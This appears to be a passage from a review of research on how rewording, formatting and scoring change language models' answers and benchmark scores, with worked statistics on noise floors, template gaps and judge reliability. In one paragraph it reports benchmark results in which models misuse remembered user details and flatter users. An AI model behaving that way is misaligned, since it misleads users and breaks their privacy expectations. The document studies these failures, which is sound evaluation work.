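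Even a good paraphrase may change more than the wording. In Li and colleagues' example, the original mentions a spaniel before a watercolour painting, and the paraphrase mentions the painting first. The order should not matter either, so the test is still fair, but if the model's choice changed, the tester would not know whether the wording or the order caused it.

### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is how often a model disagrees with itself when a tester repeats exactly the same prompt.

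Suppose a model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question with probability 0.9. Two runs of the same prompt then disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If a paraphrase lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.8, one run of the original and one of the paraphrase disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 26%. A tester who reported that the paraphrase changed the answer 26% of the time would mostly be reporting noise, because runs of the original prompt already disagree 18% of the time.

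Subtracting 18% from 26% still overstates the effect on disagreement, because the paraphrase has its own noise floor of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. The two floors average 25%, so the change in wording adds only one percentage point. In general, if the probabilities of "yes" are *p* and *q*, the disagreement exceeds the average noise floor by (*p* − *q*)². This makes moderate shifts hard to see in pairs of single answers. A better test runs each prompt many times and compares the shares of "yes", which would show a shift of 10 points. For a single question, a tester needs about 200 runs of each prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting this shift at the usual 5% significance level. Fewer runs per question are enough if the tester only wants the average shift over many questions.

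Noise floors vary greatly between models. Li and colleagues ran each ProtectionBench prompt four times. GPT-5.6 Sol never switched between the two choices on 92% of the prompts, compared with only 25% for MiniMax M3. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this noise, but then the test doesn't show how people will experience the system at its normal temperature.

Cho and colleagues reran the roughly 99,000 pairs of inputs that had failed in their first run. Over ten runs in total, 28% of the pairs failed every time, and almost 40% failed in five runs or fewer. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. But it seems to be a concern for anyone who wants to know whether a particular failure is real, because a single run can't distinguish a pair that always fails from one that usually passes.

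Some changes in wording affect a model's output much more than rerunning the same prompt does. In *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to search the web and recommend products. They measured the overlap between two sets of recommended brands by dividing the number of brands in both sets by the number in at least one. When they repeated a prompt, the average overlap was 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. When they made only cosmetic changes, such as "best CRM" to "top CRM" (software for managing customer relationships), the average was 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.36).

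This gap is probably too large to be an artefact, but its exact size is uncertain. Jack and colleagues measured the noise floor on 50 prompts and the effect of rewording on a separate set built from about 20, and some prompts may be noisier than others. They also treated "recommend a CRM" and "compare top CRMs" as cosmetic variants, though these are arguably different requests. A better design would measure the noise floor by repeating the same prompts it rewords.

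*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports a much smaller effect for 42 models answering open-ended prompts. On a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical texts, responses to the same prompt averaged 0.821 and responses to paraphrases of it averaged 0.781, so most of the variation was present without any rewording. Both results can be true because two responses can be similar overall and still recommend different brands.

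### Flip rates and spread across templates

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of answers that change after a given change to the prompt. It does not require knowing the correct answers, but it includes the noise floor and does not show whether the flips go mostly in one direction. It also misses changes in probability that leave the final answer the same, a problem with comparing final answers that Rawal and Toneva (2023) raise in *Perturbed Examples Reveal Invariances Shared by Language Models*. At a temperature of 0, a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.55 is not a flip, but a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 is.

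Studies of accuracy often compare scores across equivalent templates, which are fixed wordings and layouts for inserting different questions. They may report the standard deviation of the scores or the best-to-worst gap, which is the highest score minus the lowest. Like a single accuracy score, both can hide changes in many individual answers. The standard deviation also understates rare large drops in score. If eleven templates score 80% and a twelfth scores 50%, the standard deviation is about 8 points and the gap is 30.

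A less obvious defect of the best-to-worst gap is that it grows with the number of templates even if they are all equally good. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% under each of 12 templates, and the tester scores each template on its own 200 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points. The highest and lowest of 12 independent draws from a normal distribution are on average 3.26 standard deviations apart, so the expected gap is about 9 points.

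| Number of equally good templates | Expected gap from chance alone (points) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 6.6 |
| 12 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 12.7 |
| 100 | 14.2 |

The standard deviation would stay near 2.8 points throughout. A gap of 14 points across 100 templates could therefore be weaker evidence of prompt sensitivity than a gap of 9 points across five. Testers can reduce the problem by using the same questions for every template, so that no template benefits from an easier set. They can also report percentiles of the scores, such as the 10th and 90th, which do not keep moving apart as they add templates. Jack and colleagues describe a method called PromptEval, which combines information across templates and questions. It can estimate such percentiles for 100 templates with about as many evaluations as it takes to fully test two.

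Measures that count different answers have a similar defect, because adding variants can lower measured consistency even when the model is no more confused. If each variant independently has a 5% chance of producing a stray answer, the chance that none does is 90% with two variants but 74% with six. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that models' consistency fell as the number of paraphrases rose from none to five, and interprets this as growing confusion. But consistency fell in nearly the same way when the paraphrases came in reverse order, so the number of variants seems to matter more than which ones they are.

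When a test is meant to compare models, testers may rank the models under each template and compute the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and −1 means it is reversed. The correlation does not measure how much the scores change. If a new template lowers every model's score by 20 points, the correlation is still 1. If three models score within 0.2 points of each other, random variation can reverse their order and produce a correlation of −1.

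### Sensitivity, consistency and POSIX

Errica and colleagues propose two measures for classification tasks. Sensitivity describes how much the predicted class varies over rewordings of the instructions. For each input, they average the model's predictions over all the rewordings to get a probability *p*(*y*) for each of the *C* possible classes, and then compute the normalised entropy:

*S* = −Σ *p*(*y*) ln *p*(*y*) / ln *C*.

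Sensitivity, *S*, is 0 if every rewording gives the same class and 1 if the predictions are spread evenly over all the classes. If 27 of 30 rewordings give one class and three give another, *S* is 0.47 in a task with two classes but 0.18 in a task with six, so the values are hard to compare between tasks. Sensitivity also includes sampling noise. A model that says "yes" with probability 0.9 under every wording is invariant, but its sensitivity is 0.47. Errica and colleagues largely avoid this by setting the temperature to 0.

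Their second measure, consistency, requires labelled data. For two inputs that belong to the same class, it equals 1 minus the total variation distance between their averaged predictions. High consistency with noticeable sensitivity suggests that rewordings cause the same mistakes on many inputs, so improving the prompt may help. Low consistency suggests that some inputs are harder for the model than others. The name is slightly misleading, because a model whose predictions never change with the wording can still have low consistency. When Llama 3 70B sorted texts from the Web of Science database into seven classes, rewording the instructions made little difference (average sensitivity was 0.04), but the model often put texts of the same class into different categories (consistency was 0.48).

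These measures do not work well for open-ended responses, which may differ on every run. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, instead ask how much the probability of a given response changes under a different prompt. Take *N* equivalent prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and let *y*ⱼ be the model's response to *x*ⱼ and *L*ⱼ its length in tokens. The index for this set of prompts is

ψ = 1 / (*N*(*N* − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 / *L*ⱼ) × |ln(P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ᵢ) / P(*y*ⱼ | *x*ⱼ))|.

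If a 20-token response is ten times less likely under another prompt, that pair contributes ln 10 / 20, or about 0.12. POSIX is the average of ψ over many sets of prompts. Computing it doesn't require reference answers, and it detects changes in confidence even when the response stays the same. It also distinguishes a model that always gives the same wrong answer from one that gives a different wrong answer each time, which accuracy cannot do.

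Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight small open models from 2023 and 2024. Changing the template had the largest effect on multiple-choice questions, while paraphrasing usually had the largest effect on open-ended tasks. For Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions, the index was 1.11 across templates, 0.11 across paraphrases and 0.09 across spelling errors.

Because POSIX measures changes in text, it can be high even when two prompts lead to responses that mean the same thing in different words, as Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge. Dividing by response length can also hide an important change. If a paraphrase makes the word "not" a thousand times less likely in a 200-token medical answer and changes nothing else, that pair contributes only 0.03. The tester also needs the probability of any given response, which many commercial services do not provide.

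### Separating intent, wording and chance

A model's answers should vary when users want different things. Kunievsky and Evans therefore divide the variation in a model's answers into three parts, due to the user's intent, the wording and chance. Let *v* be a number taken from the answer, *I* the intent and *p* the prompt that expresses it. Then

Var(*v*) = Var(E[*v* | *I*]) + E[Var(E[*v* | *p*] | *I*)] + E[Var(*v* | *p*)].

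The first term is the variance in the average answer across intents. The second is the variance in the average answer across wordings of the same intent, and the third is the variance across repeated answers to the same prompt.

Suppose a model estimates the length of two journeys, and each question comes in two wordings. The average answers to the two wordings are 10 and 12 hours for the shorter journey and 20 and 22 hours for the longer one, and repeated answers to each prompt have a variance of 4. The averages for the two journeys are 11 and 21 hours, so intent contributes a variance of 25. Each wording's average is 1 hour from its journey's average, so wording contributes 1. The total variance is 30, of which 83% comes from intent, 3% from wording and 13% from chance.

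Kunievsky and Evans applied this to 15 questions about travel, personal finance, logistics, health and social planning. Each question had three versions with different values, such as 150, 500 or 1,000 boxes to fit into rental trucks, and a change of value counted as a change of intent. They gave five models 50 wordings of each version and collected 50 answers to each prompt, for a total of 7,500 answers per question from each model. GPT-4o-mini then extracted the final number from each answer.

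| Question | Model | Intent | Wording | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax owed on a given income | Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Federal tax owed on a given income | Llama 3.2 3B | 35.1% | 2.2% | 62.7% |
| Trucks needed for a number of boxes | Llama 3.3 70B | 80.5% | 2.3% | 17.3% |
| Trucks needed for a number of boxes | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.4% | 4.8% | 92.8% |
| Travel time to Sydney from a given city | Gemma 3 27B | 1.1% | 37.9% | 61.0% |

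On average, chance accounted for the largest share of the variation in every model, which is unsurprising because many of the questions left room for different assumptions. Intent generally accounted for a larger share in larger models. Wording also accounted for a slightly larger share in these models, which might suggest that they were more sensitive to it.

A model can be more sensitive to wording even if wording accounts for a smaller share of the variance in its answers, because the share also depends on the total variance. For travel time to Sydney, wording accounted for 9.2% of the variance in Llama 3.3 70B's answers and 5.8% in Llama 3.1 8B's. But the total variance was 14.9 for the larger model and 63.3 for the smaller one, so wording contributed about 1.4 and 3.7 respectively. The smaller model's estimates moved more with the wording, and wording's share was smaller only because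 they also varied more by chance.

The share from intent also depends on the tester's choices. If the three versions had asked about 500, 501 and 502 boxes, even a perfect model would have had a share near zero. The shares are therefore more useful for comparing models on the same question than for comparing questions. Small shares from wording can also mislead, because with only 50 answers per prompt, the averages for different wordings differ somewhat by chance. If nearly all the variation is random and the tester does not correct for this, wording will appear to cause about 2% of the variation even in a model whose answers don't depend on wording.

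Variance can be calculated only for numerical answers, so for categories, such as recommended holiday destinations, Kunievsky and Evans divide up the entropy instead. The part due to wording is how much knowing the wording reduces uncertainty about the answer once the intent is known. This solves the problem of noise in Errica and colleagues' sensitivity measure. If a model says "yes" with probability 0.9 under every wording, the part due to wording is zero and all the entropy counts as chance.

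### Reporting uncertainty

Two samples from the same distribution will usually differ somewhat. If a model says "yes" with probability 0.9 under both of two wordings and the tester runs each 50 times, the shares of "yes" answers will differ by about 5 percentage points on average. To check whether a difference is larger than chance would produce, the tester can pool all the answers, randomly reassign them to the two wordings thousands of times, and count how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. Testing many changes requires a stricter threshold, since 40 harmless changes would produce about two false failures at the 5% level.

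Prompts that closely resemble each other should not count as independent evidence. The 285 ProtectionBench prompts describe only 34 situations, many of them repeated with a different breed of dog or a person of a different age. Li and colleagues therefore calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole situations, which usually gives wider intervals that reflect the uncertainty more accurately than resampling single prompts.

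They ran the 262 accepted paraphrases four times each on four models and compared the results with the responses to the original prompts. This table gives the share of responses that put the person or animal first.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% | 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% | 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
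| Kimi K3 | 16.7% | 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% | 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

All four intervals include zero, so Li and colleagues found no reliable shift, though they note that other rewordings could have an effect. But failing to detect a difference doesn't show that a system is invariant. To show invariance within a tolerance ε, the whole interval should lie between −ε and +ε. None of the four models meets this standard at a tolerance of 5 points. At 10 points, all but Jev do, and Jev's interval includes a drop of 22 points. These figures are also averages over all the prompts, so opposite switches in different situations could cancel out. To rule that out, a tester would have to compare the answers prompt by prompt, with enough repeats to separate real switches from noise.

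## Task accuracy under reworded and reformatted prompts

Two large studies in 2023 and 2024 challenged the assumption that a language model gets about the same benchmark score with any sensible prompt template. Benchmarks are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and researchers usually compare models by their scores on them. For years, most researchers made this assumption and put the questions into a single template.

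### Separators, spaces and capitals

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts. They treated a template as a series of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. They varied the separators, spacing, capitalisation and option numbering, for example from (A) to [A] or II. They kept the descriptors' wording and the order of the fields, so "PASSAGE - " could replace "Passage: " but "Text: " could not. Each prompt also contained one or five solved examples in the same format.

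The tests covered 53 tasks with a fixed set of answers. With ten random formats per task, the median accuracy gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for Llama 2 13B. One task was to decide whether a passage concerned a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Llama 2 7B got 4% right when colons followed the words "passage" and "answer", and 83% when they did not. Random guessing would have given 25%, so the colons seem to have made the model favour wrong labels.

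The median gap is less alarming than the largest gaps. With 1,000 questions per format, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 5 points among ten equally good formats. But chance cannot explain gaps of 15 points or more, which appeared in a fifth of the tasks in every test of Llama 2.

No format was good for every model. If one format did worse than another on one model, it also did worse on a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The choice of format could therefore decide which model looked better. When either Llama 2 13B or 70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

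Testing every format on every question is expensive, and improving a format step by step does not work, because one small change reveals almost nothing about the effect of the next. Sclar and colleagues therefore wrote FormatSpread, a program that estimates the gap from a limited number of tests:

1. Pick a random set of formats, and give each a probability distribution for its accuracy, centred on the accuracy of the task's original format.
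2. Draw one random number from each distribution and choose the format with the highest number.
3. Test that format on a small batch of new questions and update its distribution with the results.
4. Repeat until half the budget is gone, then use the other half to look for the worst format by choosing the lowest number each time.

This method is called Thompson sampling. A format with few tests has a wide distribution, so the number drawn from it is sometimes high and the format gets another test, while a format that keeps failing soon stops being tested. Fully testing 320 formats on 2,500 questions takes 800,000 runs, but FormatSpread came within two points of the true gap with 40,000 runs.

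With 320 formats, the median gap was 17 points for Llama 2 70B and 6 points for GPT-3.5, and the largest gaps were 88 and 56 points, respectively. These figures cannot be compared with those for ten formats, because the gap grows with the number of formats.

### Reworded instructions and model rankings

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks with reworded instructions, covering about 6.5 million combinations of model, instruction template and question. For 25 tasks, they used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase the instructions, and a team member removed the faulty paraphrases, leaving about 240 per task in one benchmark and 175 in another. For the other 14, they used templates that other researchers had written by hand.

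Kendall's *W* measures how well the templates agree on the ranking of the models. It is 1 if every template gives the same ranking and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. *W* was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks. On one of the reasoning tasks, the model T0pp ranked first of 11 under one template and ninth under another.

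For 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of templates produced roughly opposite rankings of the models. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a few extreme pairs are likely when 175 templates form about 15,000 pairs and each score comes from only 100 questions. Kendall's *W* is more informative because it uses all the templates.

Replacing the word "excludes" with "lacks" in prompts lowered Flan-T5-large's score by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B scored 74% with its best template but averaged 17% across all templates. Mizrahi and colleagues conclude that a company building one fixed template into a product should look at the best score, while someone who wants to know how well a model performs on varied instructions should look at the average.

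### The scoring objection

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They find it odd that a new template would so easily disrupt models trained on a wide range of instructions. Earlier studies mostly used heuristic scoring, which applies fixed rules and can mark a correct answer wrong when a template changes only its phrasing.

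One common scoring rule requires an exact string. If that string is "B" and the model replies "the second option", a correct answer is marked wrong. Another rule compares the probabilities of the option letters as the next token and takes the most likely letter as the answer, without having the model write a reply. But a chat model might have begun its reply with "The correct answer is". Every letter then has a tiny probability, and the most likely letter may not match the answer the model would have written.

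Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The instructions, option labels and requests for an answer varied between templates, but the questions stayed the same. The researchers scored the responses with heuristics and also used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each response matched the correct answer in meaning.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 9B scored from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under heuristic scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the model judge, the standard deviation fell to half a point, and the average rank correlation between templates for the four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Using GPT-4o mini as the judge gave nearly the same results.

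The change was smaller on GPQA Diamond, a harder set of graduate-level science questions. The rank correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to 0.50, so their ranking still depended heavily on the template. Hua and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.90 for all seven models, but adding three clearly stronger models makes any ranking look more stable.

Fixed rules can work if they recognise different ways of writing the same expression. The rules for the mathematics benchmark MATH did, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method.

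Mizrahi and colleagues' results are especially open to this objection. They required exact matches on 29 of 39 tasks and scored the other ten with an automatic script, which appears to have had an error for one task. For their main results, Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities of the valid answers, a method Hua and colleagues also criticise. But most of the models in Sclar and colleagues' study had no instruction tuning, and the solved examples showed where the answer should go, so the most probable option was probably a fair measure of the model's answer.

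Sclar and colleagues had partly anticipated the objection. When they required exact matches instead, the median gap rose from 7.5 points to between 12 and 28, depending on the model, partly because models often gave none of the valid answers. Hua and colleagues tested newer models, so their experiment cannot show how much of the original 76-point gap came from scoring.

*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that different models had the same best template on only about 30% of datasets. This disagreement may partly reflect the scoring, which used word overlap with a reference answer and ranked answer options by probability.

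A badly formatted answer is a real failure in some uses but not in others. A person can understand "the second option", but a program that accepts only a single letter can't process it. Heuristic scoring is therefore appropriate when such a program will read the answers.

### Stable averages and unstable answers

To check the model judge, Hua and colleagues asked people to mark one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, under all 12 templates. The people's marks closely matched the judge's. They also showed how often the correctness of the model's answer to the same question changed between templates.

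| Benchmark | Model | Same correctness under all 12 templates | Fleiss' κ | Maximum average disagreement between two templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 9B | 86% | 0.77 | 12% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 9B | 80% | 0.73 | 14% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 0.67 | 16% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% | 0.73 | 14% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% | 0.79 | 11% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% | 0.79 | 11% |
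| All six | Both | 73% | 0.81 | 9% |

Fleiss' κ measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. The last column follows from κ. If a share *a* of all the answers are correct, two templates disagree on about (1 − κ) × 2*a*(1 − *a*) of the questions on average. For a given κ, this share is largest when *a* is one half.

Hua and colleagues take these figures as evidence that templates hardly matter. Yet on GPQA Diamond, the model's correctness changed at least once on 48% of the questions. That figure depends on the use of 12 templates, and switching from one template to another would change at most about 16% of the marks. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 52% of questions with no change in correctness runs from about 38% to 66%. However, marking answers only as right or wrong misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

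If such changes are random, they largely cancel out in the average score. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and for each of 140 of them the template determines with equal probability whether the model answers correctly or incorrectly. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5.9, which is only 0.6 points of the overall score. Gemma 2's results on ARC-Challenge are similar, with correctness changing on 14% of the sampled questions but the score having a standard deviation of half a point. Such a score is reliable for comparing models, even though the wording may affect whether the model answers a particular question correctly.

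### Model judges and their own prompts

Rewording a model judge's prompt can also change the marks it gives. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested five models as judges, with five wordings of each set of marking instructions and a temperature near 0. When the wording stayed the same, agreement between repeated marks had a Fleiss' κ of 0.89. Across different wordings, κ averaged 0.40 in the paper's table of results, although its text gives an overall figure of 0.24. Human annotators who worked from the reworded instructions reached 0.80.

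Marking the correctness of answers against a reference is the closest of these tasks to what Hua and colleagues' judge did. On this task, κ averaged 0.47 and ranged from 0.20 for the worst judge to 0.85 for the best, GPT-oss-120B. But the judges gave marks from 1 to 5, and κ counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement. Judges should be more consistent when they only have to decide whether an answer is right. Hua and colleagues also checked their judge against people, so their main result probably holds.

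The problem is more serious when researchers use scores on a scale to rank models. On questions about Wikipedia passages, rewording the judge's instructions changed the models' positions in 43% of comparisons, and GPT-4o ranked from first to third among four models. But for one set of everyday conversations, the ranking never changed.

Other evidence is also mixed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two equivalent prompts led GPT-4o mini to prefer the same response on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1 mini on seven, but ten questions are too few for a reliable estimate. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, repeated its marking with newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and with changed prompts. Its conclusions about finding flaws, constructiveness and novelty held up. Scores for depth of analysis were more sensitive, and rose for every reviewer when examples were removed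 from the prompts. The examples tell the judge what to look for, though, so removing them is more than a change of wording.

### Rewording the questions themselves

Unlike Hua and colleagues, who kept the questions fixed, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded them in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They tested 13 models, up to GPT-4.1, on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases and checked that each asked for the same information as the original. A second model checked that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. The tested models answered in free form without random sampling. A rubric sorted factual answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and the mathematics marking treated 0.25 and 1/4 as equal. These results are therefore much less open to the scoring objection.

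This table shows some of the results. A majority change means that the most common mark across all wordings of a question differed from the mark for the original wording. A conflict means that at least two wordings received different marks.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Average accuracy, all wordings | Majority changes | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA (facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
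| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4.1, GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9% | 18.3% | 23.1% | 39.2% |

Average accuracy usually moved by less than five points, as Hua and colleagues would expect, but many individual marks changed. The clearest case is Qwen 3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, where taking the majority mark for each question left accuracy at exactly 16.9% but changed the marks on 23% of the questions. Some of these changes are between a wrong answer and no attempt, rather than between right and wrong. On SimpleQA, the same model was right only about 1% of the time but had conflicting marks on 47% of questions, so nearly all of those conflicts must be between a wrong answer and no attempt.

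Faulty paraphrases may explain some of the fall in accuracy on GSM8K, where models as different as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 32B all lost 4 to 5 points. People who checked about 1,250 paraphrases agreed 92% to 98% of the time that the questions had exactly the same meaning, so a few paraphrases may have been bad enough to mislead any model. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

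The wording of the wrong options also affects accuracy in multiple-choice tests. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) paraphrased only these options and found that accuracy on ARC-Easy, another set of science questions, fell by 12% to 13% for models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights. It reports that frontier models are also sensitive to phrasing. The small models had failed some multiple-choice questions that they could answer in free text, so part of the effect may come from the test format.

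### Best and worst cases

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects. The study gave eight open models 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K with the original wording. It answered only 38.2% of the problems correctly under every wording, but 99.2% under at least one. The gap between these last two percentages averaged 74.7 points across all models and benchmarks.

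These measures capture extremes, and like other counts of differing answers, they depend on the number of rewordings. With every rewording included, correctness changed on 67% of problems, but a single random rewording changed it on only 30% of those, or about 20% of all problems. Strong models also lose more than they gain partly because a model that scores 93% can gain at most 7 points.

Some rewordings also went well beyond a paraphrase, such as turning a problem into computer code, removing some of its content, or breaking it into a series of smaller questions. Breaking problems into smaller questions made 49% of correct answers wrong, compared with 12% for adding white space. In one example, Phi-4 had to add up the thicknesses of four books and replied that it had too little information. The paper shows only part of this rewording, and that part contains questions but no measurements.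 If the full version also left out the measurements, the model's reply was correct.

A model marked the answers, so exact string matching cannot explain the results, but Thakur and colleagues did not compare its marks with human ones. Using other models to write and check the rewordings and mark the answers lowered the average share of problems spoiled by at least one rewording from 46% to between 34% and 36%. The ranking of models by fragility hardly changed.

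Qwen 3 8B scored 48% on the original GSM8K problems in this study but 93% in Faghih and colleagues' tests. The 45-point gap suggests that something in this study's set-up, such as a length limit or the marking, lowered the model's score. Llama 3.1 8B scored about the same in both studies, so the problem may not affect every model.

### Medical questions

In medicine, even rare changes of answer could be dangerous. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on medical exam questions, with 100 questions per condition. One set of prompts replaced medical terms with synonyms, such as "pyrexia" for "fever", and another rearranged or rephrased the sentences. The share of valid responses fell from 98–99% to about 96% with synonyms and to 93–95% with changed sentences. Models also followed formatting instructions less often.

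In one example, rearranging the sentences changed a model's diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs, but the overall figures do not show how often this happens. Alkaeed's conclusion calls the fall a loss of accuracy, but the paper defines the measure as the share of valid responses, not correct ones. The other measures are how well responses follow instructions and how closely they resemble a reference text. All of these can fall when the form of an answer changes but its medical content does not, so the scoring objection applies here too.

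With 100 questions, a five-point fall in one model is close to what chance could produce, but chance is less likely to explain the same fall in all five models. Some replacements were also not equivalent, such as "stethoscope" for "auscultation", which means listening to sounds inside the body. The study is a reason to test current medical systems, but its models are too old to show how those systems behave.

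### Frontier models

Most tests of more recent frontier models have been small checks within studies of other topics. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the questions changed the ranking, with GPT-5.5 (77) and Claude Opus 4.7 (74) scoring above the paper's own search system (66). However, the paraphrases came from a different set of questions from the main comparison, so the wording may not have caused the change. Claude Opus 4.7 also wrote the paraphrases, which may have given it an advantage.

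*PersistBench* (2026) tests whether models misuse what they remember about a user, for example by bringing details from one part of the user's life into an unrelated conversation. On 50 samples, paraphrasing changed the failure rate from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. In a related test of flattery, GPT-5.2 failed 52% of the time with either wording. These averages are fairly stable, but GPT-5.2 may have failed on different samples with each wording.

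*CombEval* (2026) avoids this problem by also counting how often a model solves both versions of a problem. Its problems ask how many ways there are to arrange or choose things, and a solver program checked that each rewrite was equivalent to the original. Each model scored about the same on both versions, but DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash solved noticeably fewer problems in both versions than they did in each version separately, so some of their correct answers depended on the wording. The latest and strongest models in the test kept more of their correct answers when the wording changed.

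## How the form of a yes-or-no question changes the verdict

Language models often answer "no" when asked whether to take an action in a moral dilemma, and "no" again when asked whether to do the opposite. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a person on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model may say "no" to leaving the call to help and "no" to staying on the call. These answers contradict each other, because the person has to do one or the other.

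Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025, *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*) compared people with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Their first study gave 22 problems to the models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. According to PsyPost, 13 were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the second study, with 474 people, they reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways. The third, with 491 people, used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. On these, according to 404 Media, the average difference between "yes" and "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

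The bias persists in newer models. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put similar pairs of questions to three of them with reasoning switched off. The share of pairs answered "no" twice exceeded the share answered "yes" twice by 33 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 58 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 86 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The dilemmas were more serious than the Reddit ones, so these figures do not show that the bias has grown.

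### Saying "no" and doing nothing

A preference for "no" is easy to confuse with omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, because answering "no" often means doing nothing. Cheung and colleagues found both biases in the models. They could distinguish the two because they varied both which option required action and which option "yes" endorsed.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on 218 scenarios, each in two versions. In one scenario, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction, and the question is whether to have the deer killed. In the second, the friend is about to kill it, and the question is whether to stop this. Models answered "no" to both questions in between 6% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) and 55% (Gemma 3 12B) of scenarios.

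Lee and colleagues interpret this as omission bias. But "no" means doing nothing in both versions, so a simple tendency to answer "no" could explain the result, as it could for the chatbots that seemed to favour existing policies. The rates also depend on how they chose the scenarios. They kept those in which a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher gave conflicting answers. The average rate was about 30% on these scenarios, compared with 17% on a random sample of all the valid ones.

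### Option order and answer letters

Earlier research on multiple-choice questions had found that models respond to the position and label of an option as well as its content. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka reported in 2024 that reordering the options shifted results by 13% to 75%. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) uses "position bias" for a preference for options in a certain place, and "selection bias" for a preference for labels such as "A" or "B". Llama 2 showed selection bias when Oh and Demberg relabelled the driving dilemmas, since it favoured "(B)" whichever action that label stood for.

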